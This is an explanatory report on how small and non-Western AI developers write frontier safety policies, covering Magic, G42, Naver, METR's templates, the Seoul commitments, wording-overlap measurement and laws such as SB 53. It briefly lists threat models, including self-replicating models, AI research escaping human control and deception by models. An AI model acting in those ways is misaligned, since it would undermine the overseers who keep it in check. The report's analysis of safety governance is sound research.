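# Template safety policies at small and non-Western AI developers

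## What an AI safety policy is and who publishes one

An AI safety policy is a document in which a developer of AI models explains how it will assess and limit the severe risks those models could pose, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Many developers call theirs a frontier safety framework, with "frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day. American laboratories published the first of these policies in 2023. Smaller companies, and companies in Asia and the Gulf, have since published documents with much the same structure. It is unclear how much an outsider can learn from such a document about what the company does.

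Magic, a startup that builds models for writing software, has an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness Policy. In it, Magic promises to add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy if one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems for scoring coding models, at the end of a training run. It will add them before substantial further development and before any public release. The passage appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a research organisation that works on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

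Magic named a specific test and score in this promise, so anyone who had a model's score could tell whether it had crossed the threshold. But only Magic can run the test on a model it has not released, and the promise does not indicate whether it does. In September 2026, Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that a training run costing about $4 million had produced a model better than every publicly available open base model on perplexity tests, which measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen. These results cannot be converted into a LiveCodeBench percentage, but they make it reasonable to ask Magic whether one of its models has passed 50% and, if so, what tests it has added.

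### The parts of a safety policy

METR counts nine common elements in the policies it compares. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) sorts the contents of such policies into three broader areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. A division into seven parts is easier to follow for someone reading a policy from start to finish, and Magic's policy has something under each part.

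A policy begins with the risks it covers. Magic names four "threat models", or plausible ways a model could lead to serious harm: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and keep themselves running, and potential help with biological weapons. Magic lists automated AI research as a danger in its policy, but described it as a goal of its product in a September 2026 post. The risks covered vary with the business. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to companies, writes mainly about risks to its business users, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

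The next element is capability thresholds, the stated levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The LiveCodeBench score is an early trigger of this kind. A model that solves half the problems may be good enough at coding to deserve a closer look, though that alone does not make it dangerous. Magic describes the levels for dangerous abilities in words and calls them illustrative. One is reached when a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. According to METR, most other developers rely less on numerical test scores than Magic and xAI do.

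Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Their timing and the effort testers put in both matter. Magic checks its coding score at the end of a training run, while the South Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. A model that refuses dangerous requests can look harmless until somebody finds a way round the refusals, so seven of the twelve companies promise "elicitation", which means using extra training, better prompts or added tools to bring out everything the model can do. METR does not count Magic among the seven. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, also says it may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages.

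Some of Magic's safeguards limit what users can get from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its outputs. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's controls. Magic says it will harden its systems and restrict internal access if it sees evidence that its models are proficient in the dangerous areas. It also says it will publish the full set of user-facing safeguards by the time it finishes implementing the policy. Much of the document, including the LiveCodeBench clause, therefore commits Magic to making more detailed commitments later.

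Halting conditions state when the developer will stop developing or deploying a model. If a Magic model passes the coding threshold before adequate dangerous-capability tests exist, Magic will halt further development until they do. If a model crosses one of the "red lines" for a threat model, the company will take safety measures, including a pause in the worst case. METR credits Magic with a condition for halting development but not with one for halting deployment. That judgment is debatable, since Magic also promises sufficient protections before it publicly deploys any model beyond the current frontier in coding.

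The policy also has to specify who checks all this. At Magic, the engineering team runs the coding tests and must tell the company's leadership and board as soon as it sees that a model has exceeded the threshold. A designated staff member reports to the board every quarter on the state of the policy and current scores. If Magic follows the procedure, these reports create a written record, but it is not public.

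Finally, the policy's update rules allow Magic to raise the 50% threshold or replace the benchmark, with its board's approval and input from outside advisers. A higher threshold in a later version would therefore not break a promise, but readers would have reason to ask why Magic changed it.

### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and in September of that year Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in the same year and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the newest of which, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. A company that borrowed from the 2023 text therefore used a version that Anthropic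 has since revised eight times.

A summit in Seoul turned a practice of three laboratories into a general expectation. On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the news under the headline *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives the companies' home countries. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China).

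The companies undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, sets out eight duties:

1. Assess the risks of frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
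2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and monitor how close a model is to them.
3. Explain how the company will identify and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.
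6. Adhere to these duties, with internal accountability, assigned roles and sufficient resources.
7. Report publicly on implementation, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.
8. Explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part, if they do.

Four more companies joined later. They were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, based on a comparison of the original list with the twenty signatories in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris deadline, to add signatories. In December 2025, METR counted twelve of the twenty as having published a policy.

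The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A smaller signatory whose models trail the leaders can therefore argue in good faith that the duties do not yet apply to anything it has built, even though it signed the promise to publish. METR's example policy for such companies, one of several fill-in templates now in circulation, starts with low-cost "pre-frontier" measures and switches to stricter ones once the company's models catch up.

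The Seoul commitments are voluntary. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most other efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI are voluntary too. A few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

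### Small developers and non-Western developers

Small AI developers fall into two groups. Some, such as Magic, Cohere and Mistral, train their own models with far fewer people than Google or Microsoft. A much larger number of startups only adapt large models that others have built. Large parts of a standard safety policy do not fit these startups because they cannot pause a training run at another company, although they can still weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards when they adapt it. Small developers can also be well funded. The recruiting site Wellfound lists Magic as having 11 to 50 employees and $465 million raised, but such a company lacks staff who could spend their time on evaluations and board reports.

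"Non-Western" refers to companies of any size with headquarters outside North America and Europe. The label is coarse, since South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China govern AI in very different ways.

| Developer | Home country | Group | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | United States | Small | Joined later |
| Cohere | Canada | Small | Original signatory |
| Mistral AI | France | Small | Original signatory |
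| Naver | South Korea | Non-Western | Original signatory |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Non-Western | Original signatory |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Non-Western | Original signatory |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | Non-Western | Original signatory |
| MiniMax | China | Non-Western | Joined later |
| 01.AI | China | Non-Western | Joined later |
| DeepSeek | China | Non-Western | Not a signatory |
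| Alibaba | China | Non-Western | Not a signatory |

Treating small and non-Western developers as one group would make most inferences about them unreliable. G42 and Alibaba are large, and Mistral is Western. G42's policy gives oversight to a board made up of two executives in charge of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the company's top lawyer. A startup with thirty engineers may have none of those posts, so G42's arrangements don't show what a small company can manage. Similarly, if Mistral publishes no policy, that is not evidence about developers in Asia or the Gulf. The likely reasons for a thin policy also differ. A small company may lack the staff to carry out a fuller one, whereas a large company in another legal system may have the staff but face different demands from its government and customers.

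### Substantive and ceremonial commitments

A commitment is substantive if it changes what the developer does, and ceremonial if the developer adopted it for appearance and it has little or no effect on conduct. Magic's promise, for example, is substantive if someone there checks the LiveCodeBench score when a training run ends and a score above 50% would delay the next stage of work. Many commitments probably fall in between, with developers running the test on some models and forgetting it on others.

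Researchers who study organisations use the word decoupling for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. A company that published its policy last month and is still hiring people to carry it out does not yet fit the definition, because it may close the gap. Safetywashing, a term modelled on greenwashing, is communication that makes a developer's safety conduct look better than it is. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A startup may stop following its policy because its staff are overworked, without trying to impress anybody, and a company may exaggerate its safety work in a press release while its engineers follow the policy fully.

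The update clauses in AI safety policies are close to boilerplate, which is wording that appears nearly unchanged in many organisations' documents and gives little information about any one of them. All twelve companies in METR's comparison say they will revise their policies, and Naver's statement that its framework "will be continuously updated to keep up with changing environments" could appear in any of the other companies' policies.

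Copied wording does not by itself show that a company ignores its safety policy. Signatories to the Seoul commitments are all asked to cover the same items, so their policies would be similar even if every company meant every word. Careful companies also have good reason to reuse a formula that works. In the version of its policy that METR compares, Anthropic treated two things as signs that a model might need a full assessment: a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of training resources adjusted for better methods, or six months of accumulated improvements. Naver has a similar rule, with thresholds of three months or a sixfold rise. Whether or not Naver took the idea from Anthropic, the similarity does not show whether its staff carry out the quarterly evaluation. Borrowed text may even leave a company of fifty people more time for testing. Original wording does not prove that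 a company follows its policy either. Magic's LiveCodeBench figure is clearly not boilerplate, but a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone at Magic has run the test.

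## How safety policy text reaches small developers

A company of fifty people can get most of the text of a safety policy from existing sources. It can fill in a free template, work with advisers who have helped other companies, follow an industry brief, or adopt terms from the licence of a model it builds on. METR has compared the published policies and written two templates, with blanks and bracketed notes marking what a company has to work out for itself.

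### A template for models behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for companies whose models trail the leading ones. It cites a paper from December 2024, so it dates from that month or later. A company that adopts it names three hazards: help with chemical or biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and automated AI research that outpaces safety work. The company can add others in a bracketed line. It then commits to two sets of measures, a light one that applies immediately and a heavier one that applies once its models catch up.

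Under the light "Pre-Frontier Measures", the company treats a model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as it scores below a general capability threshold, scores below separate "pre-hazard" thresholds for dangerous skills, and has not been specially trained on chemical or biological data.

The general threshold is a table of public benchmarks with a space beside each name for the company to enter a score. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, SimpleQA contains short factual questions, MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval contains small programming tasks. METR lists well-known models' scores as a guide, such as 91.0% on HumanEval for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the company is supposed to set its numbers conservatively below the best results of early 2024. A model that reaches any one of these numbers triggers the heavier measures, so a company can only make the test ineffective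 by setting all of them high.

The pre-hazard table works the same way. For biological weapons it uses ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures on which human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scored 57.4%. For cyberattacks it suggests eyeballvul, which measures how well a model finds security flaws in real software. For automated AI research it suggests LiveCodeBench, with a reference score of 48.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Magic's own trigger on that benchmark is slightly higher, at 50%, but Magic did not take it from the template, because its policy is older. An engineer can run all of these tests without hiring biologists or professional hackers, which keeps the cost low. However, the tests are less accurate, and METR acknowledges in its sample wording that simple benchmarks only approximate dangerous ability.

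If a model breaks any of the three conditions, a person or group that the template calls "[role/team]" tells the chief executive, the "[third-party auditor]" and the rest of the company that the "Frontier Measures" now apply. To anticipate this, the company promises to forecast how much more computing power it would take for its models to cross the thresholds, and to discuss the forecasts and scores with the auditor every three to six months.

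The Frontier Measures are much more demanding. The company might test a model by giving people without scientific training harmless laboratory tasks and comparing how they do with and without the model's help. Before it trains a larger model, the company has to write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next model will not cross a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and get a third party to approve it. The company repeats full testing whenever effective compute has grown fourfold and at least every six months, the same intervals Anthropic used. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it stops frontier development until it can.

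METR warns in a note that it focused on the light measures and that the heavy ones may not be adequate for the most advanced labs. This warning is more relevant now because models have improved so much since early 2024 that a startup training a competitive general-purpose model today would probably exceed at least one of the suggested scores immediately. It would then have to start with the heavy measures, which are less finished, or raise the scores, which the template allows with the approval of the startup's "[committee]".

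The fillings in the following table are invented. They show how much depends on what a company writes in the gaps.

| Blank in the template | A filling that commits the company | A filling that leaves it free |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench score | 45%, on a named release of the benchmark | "a level comparable to leading models" |
| Hazardous threshold for biological weapons | Novices complete a listed set of laboratory tasks twice as often with the model's help | "capabilities that could facilitate biological threats" |
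| [role/team] | The head of evaluations, by job title | "relevant teams" |
| [committee] | Three directors, one of them from outside the company | "senior leadership, as appropriate" |
| [third-party auditor] | A named firm under contract | "independent experts where feasible" |

The benchmark scores matter most because they determine when the Frontier Measures take effect, and those measures contain nearly every firm promise in the template, including the fourfold rule, the four-week deadline and a yearly external audit. A company that writes "comparable to leading models" instead of a number can always claim that it has not reached the threshold and so never has to keep those promises. However vaguely it fills in the template, the company still has to publish its benchmark scores with every model release and keep a public log of changes to the policy. Outsiders can check both for free.

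After the scores, the auditor's name is the most useful detail, because a reader can ask the named firm whether the company has hired it. Replacing "[role/team]" with a job title is less useful to outsiders, but it may help a good deal inside the company, because someone then knows the task is theirs.

Vague wording is not evidence that a company used a template, because large companies leave similar gaps in policies they wrote themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and they often leave unclear who has the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

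### A template that follows the law

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is longer and is meant to show what a policy could look like under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out one way of complying with the EU's AI Act. METR released it into the public domain, so a company can copy any part of it without giving credit. The early version came as an editable document in English, French and simplified Chinese. The French text, *Exemple de Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté (Projet)*, carries a notice that a large language model translated it and that it may contain errors. A developer who adapts it should check the translation before publishing promises based on it.

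METR has revised the draft as the rules changed. The April 2025 version followed the third draft of the EU Code. On 13 August 2025, METR replaced it with a version that followed the finished Code. On 18 November 2025, METR added material for California's SB 53 and a key showing whether each passage comes from the Code, SB 53 or neither.

The revisions changed substance as well as references. In April, the threshold for cyberattacks was a model that could carry out attacks with the sophistication of a nation state, at no more than the cost of human experts. A company could argue at length about whether its model met this threshold. In August, the threshold became a model that solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The EU Code requires risk levels to be measurable, which probably explains the change. For harmful manipulation, however, METR's August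 version contains only a bracketed note that the developer should define a measurable level. A company that copied the April text and never checked the source again would still have the vaguer cyber threshold.

METR does not recommend either template. Its website calls both "illustrative only", and in the November version METR adds that it does not believe the draft is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer that presents the text as METR's view of good practice would be misrepresenting METR's position.

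### Advisers, industry briefs and licences

Some developers get help directly from outside advisers. G42 credits METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, as collaborators on its policy. In its February 2025 announcement, G42 wrote that their insights helped shape its governance and risk mitigation strategies. An adviser may supply whole paragraphs or only point out what a draft has left out, and readers cannot tell which from the finished document.

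The same few organisations appear at several stages. METR writes templates, compares the resulting policies and offers to support laboratories working on one. SaferAI advised G42, and SaferAI staff later graded the published policies in the study by Stelling and colleagues. An adviser that grades a client has an interest in the outcome. Stelling and colleagues reduce this problem by publishing the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check for leniency towards G42.

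Industry briefs spread the structure of safety policies more than their wording. The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published an issue brief on the components of safety frameworks, and METR refers readers of its own index to that brief. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) opens with a list of the core components of "such Frameworks", as if describing an established type of document. Smaller companies also follow these discussions. Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) names the Frontier Model Forum among the groups the company planned to work with closely.

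Model licences bring safety rules to startups that never write a safety policy. BigScience, an international research project, released its BLOOM language model in 2022 under a licence that lists forbidden uses. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include those restrictions as enforceable terms in their own agreements with users. Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models contained a similar requirement, and DeepSeek's 2023 model licence repeated the BigScience clause almost word for word. A startup that adapts such a model and distributes the result must therefore include safety wording that it did not choose and is not allowed to change.

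Inherited terms limit what customers may do with a model but do not require the startup to test it, set capability thresholds or stop a release, so they cannot replace a safety policy. Many models also come without such terms. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which does not restrict use.

### Chinese model texts

Chinese developers can draw on domestic sources as well as METR's Chinese translation. In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, published a set of safety commitments. The first seventeen signatories included DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which had signed the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and invest in safety research. These promises are closer to the Seoul commitments than to a template with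 blanks, and a company can sign them without working out its own threshold.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, released version 1.0 of their detailed Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. Developers who use it analyse each risk by the environment in which a model operates, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make harm possible. The laboratory then applied the method to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled automated AI research, and deception by models.

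This list overlaps heavily with the hazards in METR's templates, so Chinese and American developers can find much the same risks in texts from their own countries. The technical report also gives small developers an example of the tests that have to follow once a template is filled in, which no template can provide.

### How to measure shared wording

Readers often feel that two policies sound alike. A simple calculation makes that impression precise. Split text A into every overlapping sequence of *n* words, do the same with text B, and count how many of A's sequences also occur in B:

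share of A found in B = (A's sequences that also occur in B) ÷ (all of A's sequences)

A text of *w* words contains *w* − *n* + 1 distinct *n*-word sequences if none repeats. Short sequences still match when a copy has been lightly edited, but they also match everyday phrases. Long sequences rarely match by accident, but a copyist can prevent matches by changing a word here and there.

In the policies that METR compares, Anthropic's passage on automated AI research refers to "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and Magic's to "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Anthropic's eight-word phrase contains six three-word sequences (*n* = 3).

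| Sequence in Anthropic's phrase | Also in Magic's phrase? |
|---|---|
| dramatic acceleration in | yes |
| acceleration in the | yes |
| in the rate | yes |
| the rate of | yes |
| rate of effective | yes |
| of effective scaling | no |

Five of the six three-word sequences in Anthropic's phrase also occur in Magic's, or 83%. In the other direction, the share is 63%, since Magic's ten words give eight sequences and the same five match. An overlap figure should always come with its direction, because a short text copied whole into a long one scores 100% one way and close to zero the other.

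### The templates compared with G42, Magic and Naver

The next table shows the same calculation, again with three-word sequences, for passages from the templates and the three companies' policies. The calculation ignores punctuation and bracketed figures and counts a hyphenated word as one. The passages were chosen by hand because they cover the same subjects, so the percentages do not estimate how much of a whole policy is borrowed.

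| Text A | Text B | A's sequences | Found in B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic: first sentence of its AI research threshold | METR's example framework, April 2025: same threshold | 19 | 10 | 53% |
| Magic: same sentence | METR's example framework, August 2025: same threshold | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| G42: description of offensive cybersecurity | METR's pre-frontier template: entire text | 16 | 4 | 25% |
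| Naver, 2024: rule on when to evaluate | METR's pre-frontier template: rule on when to evaluate | 34 | 0 | 0% |

Magic's 53% can't be the result of a small company copying from a template, because its policy was already in METR's comparison in 2024, before either template existed. Any borrowing went the other way, or both texts drew on an older source. METR's sentence also contains two phrases that match Microsoft's policy of February 2025, about automating "the AI R&D pipeline" and doing so "at a fraction of human labor costs". Of the 33 sequences in the April sentence, ten occur in Magic's and another eight in Microsoft's, so more than half of the sample wording was already in company policies before METR offered it to new developers. METR acknowledges this in general terms by listing its own comparison of company policies as a source for the draft.

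By August, METR had rewritten the threshold, and the only phrase it still shared with Magic's text was "machine learning researchers". Comparing a policy with only the newest version of a template can therefore miss borrowing from an older one.

G42 is the only one of the three developers that could have used the pre-frontier template, and METR advised it. But its four matching sequences all come from the phrase "in a way that could cause", which is not specific to AI. With five-word sequences, G42's share of matches drops from 25% to 7%, while Magic's drops only from 53% to 41%. This passage shows no sign that G42 copied METR's template, though METR's advice may have influenced G42 in other ways.

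G42's document also repeats its own wording. Its initial list of hazards describes the biological threshold as the point where an AI's capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats, necessitating strict, proactive measures". The cybersecurity entry is the same sentence with "cybersecurity" in place of "biological security", and seven of its ten sequences match. A threshold description that fits either danger contains little about either one. G42 describes both dangers more concretely elsewhere in the policy, so this weakness is limited to the list.

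Naver's 2024 rule combines a time limit with a jump in capability, as METR's does, but the two rules share no three-word sequence. Counting matching words misses this similarity. It cannot detect a borrowed idea that has been reworded or translated, which is a serious limitation for developers who write first in Korean, Chinese or Arabic.

Comparing a company's policy with its own earlier version can be more informative. In July 2026 Naver published its *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, which centres on the safety of its consumer services. The new version drops the rule about evaluating every three months or after a sixfold rise, along with the rest of the scale for judging whether AI systems might escape human control. Both versions include the remark that AI is imperfect "like everything else in the world".

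In their review of earlier work on AI safety policies, Stelling and colleagues list studies that compare what the policies contain or try to grade them, but none that measure shared wording. Nobody can therefore say yet how much of a typical small developer's policy comes from elsewhere, or how much overlap would be unusual.

### Innocent reasons for similar text

The most obvious innocent explanation for high overlap between policies is that they draw on the same official rules. METR's example framework, in its August 2025 version, defines cyber risk with a 22-word sentence about lowering barriers for attackers. All twenty of the sentence's three-word sequences occur in the EU Code, because METR took the sentence from there. Two companies that each copied it directly from the Code would also match perfectly, even if neither had seen the template or the other's policy. The colour key in METR's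 November version lets a researcher remove the passages that derive from the Code or from SB 53 and compare only what remains.

A shared adviser produces a subtler resemblance. If METR or SaferAI helps two developers, both policies may use its preferred terms and cover the same topics in the same order, even though each company may have argued over every number. The similarity is much easier to interpret when companies disclose who advised them, as G42 does.

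Ordinary standardisation also accounts for some of the overlap. Engineers benefit when "capability threshold" means the same thing in every policy, and an auditor who works for several developers will make fewer mistakes if their documents share a structure. Standardisation should lead to similar definitions and headings, but benchmark scores, job titles and testing dates depend on the individual company, so identical entries there need another explanation.

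More copying might improve the policies. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies a median score of 18%, and the best single policy scored 34%. A developer that adopted the strongest existing practice on each of the 65 criteria would score 51%, but it would have to copy the demanding passages, which cost money to carry out, as well as the easy ones.

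## Why developers in different countries adopt similar policies

Templates, advisers and shared official rules explain where a company gets the words of its safety policy, but they don't explain why a company in Seoul or Abu Dhabi wants such a policy at all. Sociologists have asked much the same question about schools, hospitals and city governments since the 1970s. Their main answer is institutional isomorphism, the process by which organisations facing the same pressures become similar.

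### Formal structure as ceremony

The theory goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which tried to explain why organisations have so many formal rules, job descriptions and procedures when these control so little of the work. Most researchers at the time assumed that organisations wrote them to coordinate complicated work. But field studies kept finding organisations in which staff broke the rules, managers never carried out decisions, and inspections were too vague to control anything.

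Meyer and Rowan argue that people share beliefs about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted, whether or not following them improves results. An organisation with the expected parts gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as competent and responsible. Legitimacy brings in money and makes accusations of negligence harder to sustain. The parts are also easy to find. Meyer and Rowan describe the building blocks of organisations as "littered around the societal landscape", and METR's templates fit this description.

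Standard formal structures often fit the actual work badly, but a company looks irresponsible if it refuses them and worse if it openly ignores them. Promising reform concedes that the present arrangements are inadequate. Many organisations therefore decouple, meaning that they keep the formal structure, let staff do the work as they see fit, and avoid close inspection, which would put the gap on record. As a result, organisations in one industry can look alike on paper while their practices differ widely. If this holds for AI developers, a reader can infer very little from two nearly identical safety policies about whether the companies test their models in similar ways.

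Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find results hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car, but few people can tell how much a school has taught its pupils, so schools depend more on having the right certificates and courses. An AI developer's customers soon find out whether a coding model writes working code, but nobody can observe the attack that a safeguard prevented. On this theory, a company like Magic would manage its safety policy more loosely than its product. This need not involve dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan think that people in decoupled organisations mostly act in good faith and work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

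Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, found two weaknesses in this account. First, it is hard to see how a structure could keep impressing anyone once everybody knows it doesn't affect behaviour. Second, researchers had not established how often decoupling happens or what an empty structure costs to create. The second objection still applies to AI safety policies, but the first is weaker because the policies are only a few years old and most readers cannot compare them with what happens inside the company.

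### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), DiMaggio and Powell distinguish three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from rules and from dependence on somebody powerful. A developer may publish a policy because a law requires it, or because it wants to stay on good terms with a government. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody knows what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train together, change employers and take the same idea of good practice with them.

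DiMaggio and Powell noticed that managers who each try sensibly to improve their own organisation paradoxically make all the organisations more similar. The two researchers expected the effect to depend on how much organisations rely on the same source of money or authority, how ambiguous their goals are, how uncertain their technology is, and how well organised their professions are.

AI safety easily meets the condition about uncertainty, since developers disagree even about which level of ability is dangerous. The condition about dependence is harder to meet, because Naver, G42 and DeepSeek answer to three different governments, which should make their policies differ. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers signed their own set of commitments, as one would expect of companies whose main audience is domestic.

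### Early and late adopters

The reasons for adopting a practice can change as it spreads. Tolbert and Zucker (1983) studied how civil service rules, which replaced political patronage with formal hiring procedures, spread among American cities between 1880 and 1935. Where a state required the rules, its cities adopted them quickly. Elsewhere the rules spread slowly. Until about 1915, a city's characteristics predicted whether it would adopt them, which suggests that early adopters were trying to solve a problem they had. After that, those characteristics no longer predicted adoption. By then people expected a proper city to have a civil service system, and cities without any particular problem adopted one too.

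In Tolbert and Zucker's later account of what happens in between, a few organisations first invent solutions more or less independently, and their versions differ a lot. "Champions" with a stake in the practice then define a general problem, argue that the practice solves it, and point to places where it has worked. The practice spreads to organisations that have little else in common, and the versions become more alike.

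METR fits the description of a champion well because of its comparisons and templates. But it has few success stories to offer, because it is very hard to show that a safety policy prevented a disaster. Tolbert and Zucker expect organisations to drop structures that show no results once a promising alternative comes along.

### Whom the laws reach

Legal duties are the easiest form of coercive pressure to check, because each rule defines who is covered. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

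California requires only large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists ten required subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The law doesn't set a standard for any of them, but a company has to explain its approach, review the framework every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes these as requirements that companies "can fill in as they establish best practices", so the statute works a little like a template.

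A company with lower revenue that trains a model of this size must publish only a short transparency report, with items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not misstate how they are following their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Lawmakers loosened earlier drafts by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, and removing independent audits that would have started in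 2030.

New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same thresholds that take effect on 1 January 2027. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), both laws allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. All three laws cover models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly within the state, so companies based in Abu Dhabi or Beijing can also be covered. KPMG thinks only a few companies currently qualify, though the number could grow quickly by 2030.

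California may tighten its own law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification. The state's attorney general and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

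The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below that line. Neither route depends on the provider's revenue. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their sale, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

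The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, a signatory gives its full framework to the Commission's AI Office but must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer can therefore follow a detailed policy and satisfy the Code without publishing the full text. Under the same chapter, small and medium-sized companies should have simpler ways to comply and can ask the AI Office for help.

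Some very small companies have signed the Code. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Mistral, Cohere and little-known firms such as Lawise and Open Hippo, but no Chinese developers. Most of the smallest signatories have probably never trained a model with close to 10²⁵ operations, so the safety chapter doesn't apply to them. They may have signed as an easy way to look responsible or, just as plausibly, for practical reasons, since the Code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to much smaller models.

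South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties cover systems that are trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. When the Act took effect, the ministry said no existing model met these conditions. It also promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines, which cannot exceed 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

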